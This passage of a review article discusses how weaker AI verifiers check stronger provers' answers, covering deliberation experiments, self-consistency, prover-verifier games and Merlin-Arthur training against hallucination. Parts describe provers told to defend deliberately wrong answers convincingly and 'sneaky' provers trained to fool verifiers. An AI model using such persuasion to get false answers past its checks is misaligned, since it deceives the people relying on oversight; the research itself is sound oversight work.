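| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | +34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5-pro, with restarts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | +17.3 |

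The two Gemini rows have the same precision but very different gaps. According to Zhang and colleagues' September reanalysis of the runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first answer was right on 190 of the 198 questions. Reporting every first answer without a verifier would therefore have given a precision of 96%. Flash-Lite accepted 109 of the 190 right answers and 3 of the 8 wrong ones, so most of the answers it withheld were right. The 95% confidence interval for its gap runs from −0.1 to +13.7 points.

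The September paper gives quite different figures for Sonnet and Haiku, with a precision of 93.5% on 108 questions (55% coverage) and a gap of 42.4 points. These match a run that Sedoc and colleagues report in an appendix under the label "clean". The two papers therefore describe different runs with the same models and questions. The label may mean that the earlier run had a fault, but it doesn't specify one.

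The verifier's error rate is not stable, and it varied more between runs than the precision figures suggest. In the run with 84.2% precision, the verifier had accepted without revision about 24 of the 46 answers that were wrong at the end, compared with 7 of 51 in the clean run. The benefit of stricter instructions is also uncertain. Requiring a challenge raised precision from 84.2% to 89.9% in the first set of runs, but in the clean runs precision was 91.1% with the requirement and 93.5% without it.

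The system can also get more answers accepted by restarting the whole conversation if the verifier does not accept. In the clean runs with Sonnet, restarts raised coverage from 55% to 80% but lowered precision from 93.5% to 88.6%. The number of wrong answers reported rose from 7 to 18, because each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

The questioning barely changed how many answers were right, so any benefit has to come from selecting answers. Sonnet had 151 right answers before the clean run's conversations and 147 after. GPT-5.4 went from 153 to 154, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 190 to 187.

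### Comparison with asking the same question repeatedly

Self-consistency is a simpler way to select answers. The system asks one model the same question several times and reports the answer only if all the attempts agree. Sonnet's eight attempts agreed on 72% of the GPQA questions, and the agreed answer was right on 91.5% of those. Self-consistency had higher coverage and precision than challenge-first deliberation in the same set of runs, but it used eight model calls per question instead of about six. Standard deliberation used about three calls, but its precision in that set was 84.2%.

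The clean runs don't settle whether deliberation or self-consistency selects answers better. Self-consistency reached 96.3% precision at 81% coverage, compared with 93.5% at 55% for deliberation, but in the self-consistency runs Sonnet had the advantage of being able to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.4 (97.2% precision at 90% coverage) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (97.3% at 94%) had the same advantage in their self-consistency runs. Still, none of these results show that deliberation selects answers better than asking the same question repeatedly.

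The two methods do make different mistakes. The next table compares self-consistency with challenge-first deliberation, using Sonnet's answers.

| Which method would report the answer | Questions | Reported answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 107 | 96.3% |
| Self-consistency only | 35 | 77.1% |
| Deliberation only | 22 | 59.1% |
| Neither | 34 | None reported |

Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time on 12 questions, and deliberation withheld 8 of those answers (67%). It also withheld 27 of the 130 right answers that Sonnet gave every time (21%). Deliberation withheld a much larger share of the wrong answers, so it added information that repetition did not provide. Reporting an answer only when both methods agree gives a precision of 96.3% but covers 54% of the questions.

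Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's default answer with 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They also tested a detector that measures how much the samples vary in meaning. It was good at separating other errors from correct answers, but on self-consistent errors it did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

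### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level academic questions that are harder than GPQA's. Sedoc and colleagues used 513 of its multiple-choice questions. The last two columns come from the September paper and count the prover's first answers.

| Prover and verifier | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Precision | Gap (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
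|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | −7.1 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 67% | 41.4% | +4.3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | +27.9 | 36.9% | 73.5% |

With Sonnet and Haiku the pattern reversed, and the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −13.9 to +0.1 points, so the true gap could be zero, but Haiku's acceptance was no reason to believe an answer. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as only one possible explanation, because the experiment did not measure what Haiku knew.

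The figures for Opus and Sonnet are doubtful. The May paper reports a gap of +4.3 points, but the September paper notes that the records for this pair omit changed answers. Without them, one can't tell which acceptances were unrevised.

The gap remained large for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an interval from +19.6 to +36.3 points. Acceptance was informative for this pair, but 41% of the accepted answers were wrong. Accepted answers were right 76.7% of the time in mathematics but 33.3% in physics. In engineering, they were right 31.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the other answers, though there were only 25 engineering questions.

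Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were right, as the September paper acknowledges, so Sedoc and colleagues are mistaken when they describe a collapsing gap as a warning sign that needs no answer key. A user with new questions would see that Haiku had accepted 31% of the answers, but could not tell from that number that the accepted answers were worse than the rejected ones. To find out whether a verifier is good enough, someone has to test it on similar questions with known answers.

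### Why high precision is not soundness

A precision of 93.5% seems to mean that a reported answer has a 93.5% chance of being right. That holds only for similar questions, because precision depends on how many answers were true to begin with. If b is the share of true answers, t the share of true answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of false answers that it accepts, then

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

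In the clean run on GPQA, 151 of Sonnet's 198 first answers were true (b = 76%). Haiku accepted 101 of the true answers without revision (t = 66.9%) and 7 of the 47 false ones (f = 14.9%). Precision was therefore 93.5%, since 101 of the 108 accepted answers were true.

Now suppose the verifier is exactly as good but only 20% of the answers are true. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts about 134 of the 200 true ones and 119 of the 800 false ones. Precision falls to about 53%.

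On Humanity's Last Exam, only 19% of Sonnet's first answers were true. If Haiku had accepted true and false answers at the same rates as on GPQA, its precision would have been about 51%. It was actually 15.2%, because Haiku accepted false answers at about twice its GPQA rate and true answers at less than half its GPQA rate.

Soundness doesn't depend on b, but the 14.9% measures only the mistakes Sonnet happened to make on one set of questions, so it is not a soundness bound.

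Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet defend deliberately wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of them when Sonnet had simple instructions, and 9.1% when the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing. These rates are averages over 198 questions for two sets of instructions. They are not soundness bounds either, because a different prover or a better strategy might succeed far more often.

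Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (14.9%) than of its deliberate ones, although the first figure is based on only 47 answers. This is probably because honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that both models find hard, while the deliberate ones included easy questions on which Haiku could recognise the right answer. The test therefore did not find even this prover's most dangerous false answers.

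### Errors of reasoning and errors of fact

A verifier can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the answer. Sedoc and colleagues give the example of a long chemistry derivation in which one wrong sign or ratio makes the result wrong. A verifier that asks how one step follows from the previous one may find the error even if it could not have produced the derivation. When the prover is confident of a false claim, each step may still follow from the last, and the verifier needs enough knowledge of the subject to challenge that claim.

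If a model gives Veltmann's age as "1955 − 1921 = 36", any verifier that can subtract will catch the error. If it writes "1955 − 1919 = 36", the subtraction is correct and only the birth year is wrong. If the verifier asks for more detail, the model might repeat 1919 and add that she started school in 1925, which is consistent with that birth year, so more questions about the reasoning will not expose the error.

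The distinction is sound, but Sedoc and colleagues offer weak evidence for it. They cite GPT-5.4-mini, which had 100% precision on chemistry and a gap of 46.2 points. But it accepted only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers without revision, and 15 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%. About 42 of the other 78 answers were also right. This looks more like a verifier that rejects nearly everything in chemistry than one that finds faulty steps.

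Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how a verifier's own ability matters. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, including GPQA Diamond, and then judge one another's solutions. The verifiers read each solution and gave a verdict without asking questions. Three patterns emerged:

- Verifiers recognised correct solutions more often when the problem was easy. Their ability to spot wrong solutions showed no clear relation to difficulty.
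- Errors by strong models were harder to spot than errors by weak ones.
- Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions. The relation was roughly linear for problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level.

These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to use a small model to supervise a large one on hard factual questions. Better provers make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder to find. Haiku's failure on Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern for hard problems, where a verifier below the necessary level of ability gains little from being somewhat better. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, so the particular levels are out of date, but the patterns don't seem specific to those models.

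A verifier with access to a reference record could look up Veltmann's birth date and compare it with the claim, instead of having to know the date already. The deliberation experiments do not show how much a record would help, because the verifier judged the prover's arguments from the conversation alone.

### When both models make the same mistake

With no record to check against, a verifier that shares the prover's false belief will accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong option. The tendency was stronger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Both conditions typically apply when a company's large model is paired with its smaller one.

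A model may be an especially poor judge of its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were, the study found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

This suggests choosing a verifier from another family of models, and Tan and colleagues found some support for doing so. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They then trained a small program to detect errors from a model's internal activity while it processes an answer. Adding a second model's activity improved detection of self-consistent errors, and worked better when that model was larger and from a different family.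 This method does not involve conversation, and it requires access to the second model's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely allow.

A different model is not always a better checker. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tests a method that has a model regenerate the key facts in an answer and looks for inconsistencies. On two collections of open factual questions, the method scored 0.73 and 0.66 when a small Llama model checked its own answers, and 0.71 and 0.63 when a small Qwen model checked them (1 would be perfect). On Qwen's answers, the method scored 0.80 and 0.71 with Qwen as the checker, and 0.81 and 0.70 with Llama. Switching models changed the scores by at most 0.03. A second small model may make different mistakes, but it also lacks many of the facts it would need to correct the first.

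The results for deliberation are equally mixed. In the clean runs on GPQA, a "self-play" version, in which Sonnet apparently took both roles, had a precision of 94.4% and a coverage of 63%, slightly above the figures with Haiku as verifier. When Sonnet wrote both sides of the conversation in a single response, precision was only 83.1%. Separate turns may therefore matter more than separate models, at least when the alternative verifier is much weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, the only pair with a large gap combined models from two companies, but these were also the strongest models in the test, so it is unclear whether the gap came from pairing different companies' models or from the models' strength.

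### From multiple choice to open text

All the deliberation experiments used multiple-choice questions, which make checking easier than it would be in ordinary text. Each question has one right answer, and a change of answer is easy to detect because the prover picks a different letter. The verifier can also use the other options to test the prover's answer. In the retrovirus example, two of the prover's five sub-claims explained why other options were wrong, but a user who asks when Veltmann moved to Canada usually has no list of alternatives.

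Deciding what counts as a change is harder in open text. Suppose the prover first writes that Veltmann moved to Canada in 1956 and then, after a challenge, that she moved "in the mid-1950s". If this counts as a change, the system will withhold many answers that the prover has only clarified. If it doesn't, a prover can escape a challenge by making a false claim vaguer. The protocol would need a rule for deciding when two wordings make the same claim, and another model would probably have to apply it.

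Cohen and colleagues tested open questions, but each had a single fact as its answer. A biography contains many facts, so the errors add up. Suppose the system examines a biography's 40 atomic claims in separate conversations and accepts them all. At about three model calls per claim, this takes about 120 calls. Even if precision were as high as the 93.5% in the clean run on GPQA, the accepted biography would contain between two and three false claims on average.

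## Training models to give answers a verifier can check

The language models in the deliberation experiments received instructions for their roles but no training in them. This lack of training handicaps a prover, because a model that can give the right answer may still be unable to prove it to a verifier.

Developers can write a verifier by hand and train the model to convince it, or they can train a verifier alongside the model. A hand-written verifier stays sound even if the training goes badly, but it requires an exact check for the claim, and most factual claims have none. A trained verifier needs only examples of right and wrong answers, but its soundness depends on what it learns from them.

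### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a hand-written verifier. It calls a model Self-Proving if the model answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People design the verifier for one kind of question. Before training starts, they prove that its soundness error, the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, is at most s for every question, wrong answer and prover.

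The model's own success is a separate quantity, which they call Verifiability:

Verifiability = Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from μ]

Verifiability is an average over μ, the distribution of questions, so a model with a Verifiability of 90% may fail on every question of some rare type. These failures are fairly harmless, because the user sees a rejection instead of a wrong answer marked as verified.

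The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a model with Verifiability β must answer correctly at least β − s of the time. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.01, that is at least 89%. One can estimate β without an answer key by running the verifier on new questions and counting how often it accepts. In the deliberation experiments, the acceptance rate does not give a similar bound on accuracy, because their verifier had no proven s.

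### A certificate for the greatest common divisor

The experiment in the paper concerns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model sends this answer together with two further numbers, −1 and 3, as a certificate. The verifier checks two things:

- 6 divides both 84 and 30.
- −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The first check shows that 6 is a common divisor. The second shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides −84 + 90, which is 6. No certificate can make the verifier accept a wrong answer. If the model answers 12, the first check fails because 12 does not divide 30. If it answers 3, the second check fails because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier doesn't need to use randomness or ask the model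 questions. The protocol is also complete, because a suitable pair of numbers always exists by Bézout's identity.

Amit and colleagues trained a very small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, on about a million pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. A model of this kind can learn to answer correctly more than 99% of the time. When they trained it to produce certificates as well, it gave a correct answer with a valid certificate for 60.3% of the pairs and a correct answer with an invalid one for another 38.5%.

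Most of this gap closed when the training examples included intermediate steps. Euclid's method for finding the divisor starts with 84 − 2 × 30 = 24 and 30 − 24 = 6. Working backwards, 6 = 30 − (84 − 2 × 30) = 3 × 30 − 84, which gives the certificate. A model that had learned to write out such steps before the certificate proved 96.7% of its answers. The models also proved some answers for which Euclid's method takes more steps than the examples showed, so they had learned more than to copy the steps in the examples.

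### Learning from transcripts and from verdicts

The models in this experiment learned by what Amit and colleagues call Transcript Learning:

1. An honest prover, here a program that runs Euclid's method, answers many questions and convinces the verifier each time.
2. The developers record each conversation in full: the question, the answer, and everything the two parties sent.
3. The model learns to predict these transcripts one token at a time, just as it would learn from any other text.

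They prove that the resulting model has an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε if the number of training samples is at least

4 × C² × B₁² × B₂² / ε²

C is the largest number of tokens that the prover sends in a conversation. B₁ limits the size of the parameters of some model that would work, and B₂ limits how sharply a model's outputs can change when its parameters change. According to this formula, doubling the length of the proofs quadruples the number of samples, so it helps to design a protocol with short messages. The theorem also assumes that training can't get stuck at a model that every small change makes worse when a much better model exists. This isn't guaranteed for real neural networks, so the formula can't predict how much training a language model would need.

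When there is no honest prover to record, as is often the case, Amit and colleagues propose reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model answers a question and then converses with a copy of the verifier. The training procedure discards the conversations that end in rejection and makes the accepted ones more likely. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. If it convinced the verifier once in a million attempts, a million conversations would yield one useful example. They therefore suggest training first on transcripts of an honest prover and then on the verifier's verdicts. They prove that the verdicts are enough to determine which direction to adjust the model in, but not that the adjustments eventually produce a good prover.

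Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely, as an implementation of their method. The two are similar, but this form of training may be less useful to users. If the training reward came from comparing answers with an answer key, the finished model will be right more often, but a user with a new question has no key and so no verifier to run.

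A hand-written verifier could check Nora Veltmann's date of birth if the Aldmouth archive were a table with a column for dates of birth. The model would send the row number as its certificate, and a simple program would look up the date. But if the only source is a letter in which Veltmann mentions turning thirty in the week the river froze, the program can confirm that the sentence is in the letter, but not that it implies a birth in March 1921. A model trained on that program's verdicts would learn to supply genuine quotations, whether or not they support its answers.

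### How much trouble the protocol itself causes

Merlin-Bench, the set of 100 proof tasks described earlier, gives some idea of how well general-purpose models perform without special training for a protocol. Shu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62.0 tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41.3, averaged over three runs. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

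To see why the models failed, Shu and colleagues counted "practice-level" errors in the 40 tasks with several rounds of conversation. These are errors in handling the protocol and the tools, not in the mathematical idea. They occurred in 7 of Sol's 16 failed runs (43.8%) and 18 of Terra's 31 (58.1%). A run with such an error could also have used the wrong method.

They then gave Terra three kinds of extra instructions for the same 40 tasks.

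| Extra instructions | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission | 14 |
| The general method for this type of problem | 9 |
| How the particular problem was constructed, with a strategy for solving it | 22 |

Practical advice without mathematics helped with five more tasks. The general method gave Terra a broadly correct approach more often, but it helped with no tasks because Terra failed to carry the approach out. Access to tools mattered even more. On 18 of the single-message tasks, Sol passed 12 with tools and 2 without, and Terra passed 10 with tools and 2 without.

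Shu and colleagues also tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model read records of its own or another model's attempts and wrote a study guide, which a fresh copy then read before attempting 48 tasks with software that checks formal proofs and programs. For comparison, other copies read a guide that a model had written without seeing any records. The model Terra passed 36% of the tasks with the comparison guide, 43% with a guide based on its own attempts, and 51% with one based on Sol's attempts. Sol improved from 65% to 73%, but its scores varied so much between runs that this could be chance. On two outside benchmarks, most scores rose by one to five percentage points, and one fell slightly.

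Models thus seem able to learn how to handle a protocol, and some of that skill carries over from one verifier to another. But every task in Merlin-Bench has an exact checker. A model that always recorded the verifier's messages correctly would still need a verifier that could recognise a false statement about Veltmann.

### Training the verifier too

When nobody can write an exact check, a neural network may be able to learn one. Anil and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as prover-verifier games, in which both players are neural networks. The prover receives a problem and sends a message arguing for the answer "yes", and the verifier reads the message and accepts or rejects. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for persuading the verifier. Because the prover argues for "yes" even when the right answer is "no", the verifier has to learn which arguments to trust.

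Training is meant to end in an equilibrium, where neither the prover nor the verifier could do better by changing only its own strategy, and where their strategies form a complete and sound protocol. But some equilibria don't give a useful protocol. Suppose that most claims are false, the prover always sends the same meaningless message, and the verifier always rejects. The verifier can't do better because the message gives it no information, and the prover can't do better because the verifier rejects everything.

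One remedy is to have the verifier commit to a strategy first, knowing that the prover will then choose its best reply. A verifier that accepts only valid proofs then scores better than one that rejects everything, because the prover's best reply is to send valid proofs. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) explained how this order matters for single-message proofs.

| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? |
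|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | Yes |
| The prover | No | No |

If the prover commits first, the verifier only has to cope with that prover's messages, so nothing prepares it for a different one.

### Why training may stop short of soundness

Even in the favourable case, equilibria match valid protocols only under restrictions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that Anil and colleagues allowed only provers that always send the same message for the same problem, and only verifiers that choose at random among fixed rules. They prove that without these restrictions, the match fails for at least one problem that has a valid protocol. For that problem, a protocol can be an equilibrium without being valid, or valid without being an equilibrium, even when the verifier commits first. They propose new protocols to avoid this, including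 some with many rounds of conversation and some in which the verifier questions two provers separately.

A second difficulty is that training searches for an equilibrium but may not find one. It adjusts each network in small steps and may settle where small changes no longer help, even though a very different prover would still fool the verifier. Soundness has to hold against that prover too, as it already did before training began in the greatest common divisor example.

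The result also depends on whether training minimises the average error or the worst-case error. Hammond and Adam-Day study this with two language models. A strong prover supplies a computer program, and a weaker verifier must decide whether the program meets its specification. Developers usually minimise the average error. In this task, that produces a verifier that is right about most new programs, but the prover may still be able to fool it with certain faulty ones. Minimising the worst-case error instead aims for a verifier that is hard to fool with any program. This is closer to soundness, but in practice "the worst case" means the worst of the labelled examples, so a faulty program that resembles none of them could still pass.

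Hammond and Adam-Day also discuss a 2024 experiment in which Arnesen and colleagues trained provers to argue for answers to questions. This training made verifiers more accurate when two provers argued for opposite answers, but not when one prover argued alone. With one prover and no exact check, better arguments apparently helped wrong answers about as much as right ones.

### The price of readable solutions

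Kirchner and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to make a model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier for people to follow. Training rewards a helpful prover for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training alternates between the verifier and the provers for several rounds. The idea is that a solution a weak verifier can check reliably should also be clear to a person.

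During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But the helpful prover solved only 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained purely to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, argue that the loss arises because one model has to learn two things at once, how to find the right answer and how to explain it. They give the jobs to separate models:

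1. A solver trains only to get the right answer. Its training then ends.
2. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier finds convincing. It must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.
3. A sneaky translator, which also sees the right answer, writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong one.
4. The verifier learns to tell solutions with correct answers from solutions with incorrect ones.

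For the version of this game in which the verifier commits first, Kim and Lee prove that the players are in equilibrium if and only if the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. To prove one direction, they first show that the verifier will choose a strategy with no loss, since a verifier that is always right has none. If an incorrect solution could still earn a score above zero from this verifier, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be in equilibrium. Because the rules reward any faithful translation more than any unfaithful one, the faithful translator never gains by changing the solver's answer.

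The first step assumes that the verifier can always be right. Some mathematical function does give the correct verdict every time, but a small neural network may be unable to represent it. For questions about Veltmann, the network would have to store the facts of her whole life. The theorem describes what an ideal game would achieve and doesn't bound the error of any verifier trained in practice.

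The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, both small and old by current standards. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

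The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the single prover is less secure because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could also explain much of its poor score. Translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

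Separating the solver from the translator would be useful for factual answers because a company could leave its best model unchanged and train a second one to present the evidence. It would not help the verifier with claims that can't be checked however they are presented. If the solver's answer is that Veltmann was born in 1919, a faithful translator has to present that date as clearly as it can, even if the date is wrong.

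### Training a model to read evidence critically

The work closest to factual claims uses the language model as the verifier. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers the user's question from them. The model may answer from its training instead of the passages, or guess when the passages don't contain the answer.

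*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses three roles to train a language model to answer only when the text contains the evidence it needs. Arthur is the model that answers the question. Merlin gives it a version of the passage that keeps the useful evidence, and Morgana gives it a version from which the evidence is missing. Arthur is not told which of them prepared the text. Suppose the question is how old Veltmann was when her bridge opened, and the passage contains her date of birth, the opening date, and remarks about the weather at the ceremony. Merlin hides the remarks about the weather. Morgana hides the date of birth and leaves a text that still looks relevant. Arthur should answer "34" in the first case and decline in the second.

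Merlin and Morgana are procedures that need no training or hand-marked evidence. The system hides one sentence at a time and measures the change in the probability Arthur assigns to the right answer. It ranks the sentences by this effect, and Merlin and Morgana then hide sentences from opposite ends of the ranking. In the main experiments, each hid 60% of the passage. The ranking depends on Arthur's current state, so Morgana's choices change as Arthur improves.

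The training objective is to minimise

0.25 × L(original) + 0.5 × L(Merlin) + 0.25 × L(Morgana)

For the first two terms, L is −log of the probability that Arthur gives to the right answer. For Morgana's version, L is the average of −log of the probability of the right answer and −log of the probability of declining to answer, so Arthur may do either. Standard training uses only the original passage.

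### What the guarantee covers

Deiseroth and colleagues measure two error rates on test questions. The completeness error, ε_c, is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's version. The soundness error, ε_s, is how often he gives a wrong answer with Morgana's. From these they calculate an approximate lower bound on p, which measures how reliably the selected evidence identifies the right answer:

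p ≥ 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

This converts into information. If right and wrong are equally likely beforehand, finding out which is the case is worth one bit, and the evidence provides at least 1 − H(p) bits of it, where

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If both errors are 10%, p is at least 0.8, H(0.8) is about 0.72, and the evidence provides at least 0.28 bits. This bound falls quickly as the errors grow, so a model that seems decent can have a guarantee close to zero.

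Unlike the soundness of an interactive proof, the guarantee concerns how much the answers depend on the passages, not whether a particular answer is true. It is also an average over test questions. Deiseroth and colleagues calculate it only for questions that Arthur answers correctly from the full passage, so that a model's inability to answer doesn't distort the result.

The next table compares standard training with Merlin-Arthur training for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models in the paper. Completeness is the percentage of cases without a completeness error, and soundness is the percentage without a soundness error. The last column gives the reported share of one bit.

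| Questions and training | Accuracy, full passage | Completeness | Soundness | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, standard | 84% | 99% | 24% | 0 |
| HotpotQA, Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 93% | 92% | 0.37 |
| SQuAD 2.0, standard | 81% | 99% | 84% | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Merlin-Arthur | 80% | 95% | 98% | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA, standard | 62% | 98% | 92% | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA, Merlin-Arthur | 62% | 100% | 85% | 0.55 |

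HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage, and the training set contains no unanswerable questions. Standard training taught the model to answer regardless of what it saw, and it gave a wrong answer about three times in four when the evidence was hidden. Soundness was 39% before any training, so standard training made it worse. Merlin-Arthur training raised soundness to 92% without reducing accuracy on full passages. Instructions alone were not enough, since all versions were told to decline when the passage didn't support an answer.

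TriviaQA is a weaker case because soundness fell from 92% to 85%, even though the reported guarantee rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Applying the formula to the table's percentages gives about 0.55 for standard training and 0.44 for Merlin-Arthur training, so the reported figures must depend on more than these percentages. The formula closely reproduces the HotpotQA figures, however. The TriviaQA guarantee also excludes the 38% of questions that Arthur got wrong from the full passage, where a user would most need protection.

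The guarantee also depends on how strong Morgana is. A Morgana who overlooks the most misleading selection of sentences fools Arthur less often, which lowers the measured ε_s and raises the bound. The formula therefore implies that a weak Morgana makes the guarantee too optimistic, although Parcalabescu writes in *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later post for the German company Aleph Alpha, that it would only make the guarantee too pessimistic. Parcalabescu also reports that the selections agree closely with an exhaustive search through all possible ones, which is a better reason for confidence. But even an exhaustive search covers only versions of the passage with parts hidden, not text that a hostile author has written to mislead the model.

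### A test on legal files

The post describes a stricter version of the method, in which Arthur must decline to answer when Morgana has removed the evidence. A correct answer no longer counts, because it could only have come from memory. Across five question sets, this version lowered the rate of wrong answers by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training when the evidence was insufficient.

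Parcalabescu and her colleagues also tried the method on the public files for a hydrogen pipeline in Germany. They used 100 questions, each about whether the project meets a particular legal condition. The possible answers are yes, no, and "the file does not settle this", which is correct for 22 of the questions. One question is whether the project qualifies for an exemption from nature-protection rules. The exemption must be necessary either because of an overriding public interest or to avoid unreasonable hardship. The file contains nothing about hardship, and it mentions an overriding public interest in hydrogen pipelines only in support of a different request. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 took this as enough and answered yes.

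Aleph Alpha's own model, trained with the Merlin-Arthur method on quite different material, recognised 20 of the 22 unsettled questions. The same model without this training recognised 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and two other commercial models recognised 16 each, and Claude Opus 5 recognised 6. The company was testing its own product, and each model answered each question only once, in August 2026, so the difference between Aleph Alpha's model with and without the training is more informative than the ranking of the models.

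Aleph Alpha's model gave 5 wrong verdicts on the 100 questions and Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Parcalabescu describes Opus 4.8 as the most accurate system overall. If both are true, Aleph Alpha's model must have been so cautious that it declined to answer at least ten questions that the file did settle. Developers can shift the balance between wrong answers and declined ones by changing the weight on Morgana's term in the training objective, but the method doesn't include a way to choose that weight.

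The method also cannot detect errors in the documents, as acknowledged in both publications, because Merlin and Morgana only hide sentences and do not test whether the remaining ones are true.

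## Claims that depend on human judgement or an outside database

Suppose a language model claims that caffeine improved students' learning in most well-conducted studies. To justify this claim, the model would have to search the literature, discard studies with serious flaws, read the rest and count the results. A verifier who repeated all this would save no work by using the model.

Theorists describe such a task as a computation with an oracle. The computation is a fixed procedure that anyone can inspect, but some of its steps depend on the oracle's answer to a question. Here the oracle might be an expert who decides whether a study has a clear flaw, or a database of published results. The verifier can question the oracle but cannot see how it reaches its answers. The claim counts as true if the procedure ends in "yes" when it uses the oracle's real answers. A proof therefore shows what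 those answers support, which may differ from the truth. A useful protocol lets the verifier ask the oracle far fewer questions than the full procedure requires.

### Why the usual protocols fail

The sum-check protocol, mentioned earlier as a component of proofs of inference, illustrates the problem. Suppose the prover claims that exactly three of four studies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, are positive. Suppose at first that a simple rule determines the results, so that a study is positive if at least one digit of its number is 1. If the digits are x and y, the formula x + y − xy gives 1 for a positive study and 0 for a negative one. The formula also has values for other numbers, such as x = 5, and the verifier uses these values.

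1. The prover adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. At x = 0 and x = 1 this equals 1 and 2, and the verifier checks that they add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, where x + 1 equals 6.
3. The prover sends the formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this equals 5 and 1, and the verifier checks that they add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7, where 5 − 4y equals −23. It then puts 5 and 7 into the original formula, which also gives −23, and accepts.

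A prover who claimed that all four studies were positive would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false expression would almost certainly differ from the true one at the verifier's random number. The prover would then have to keep lying until the verifier caught the lie in the last step. With 30 digits instead of two, the same method checks a sum of a billion terms in 30 rounds.

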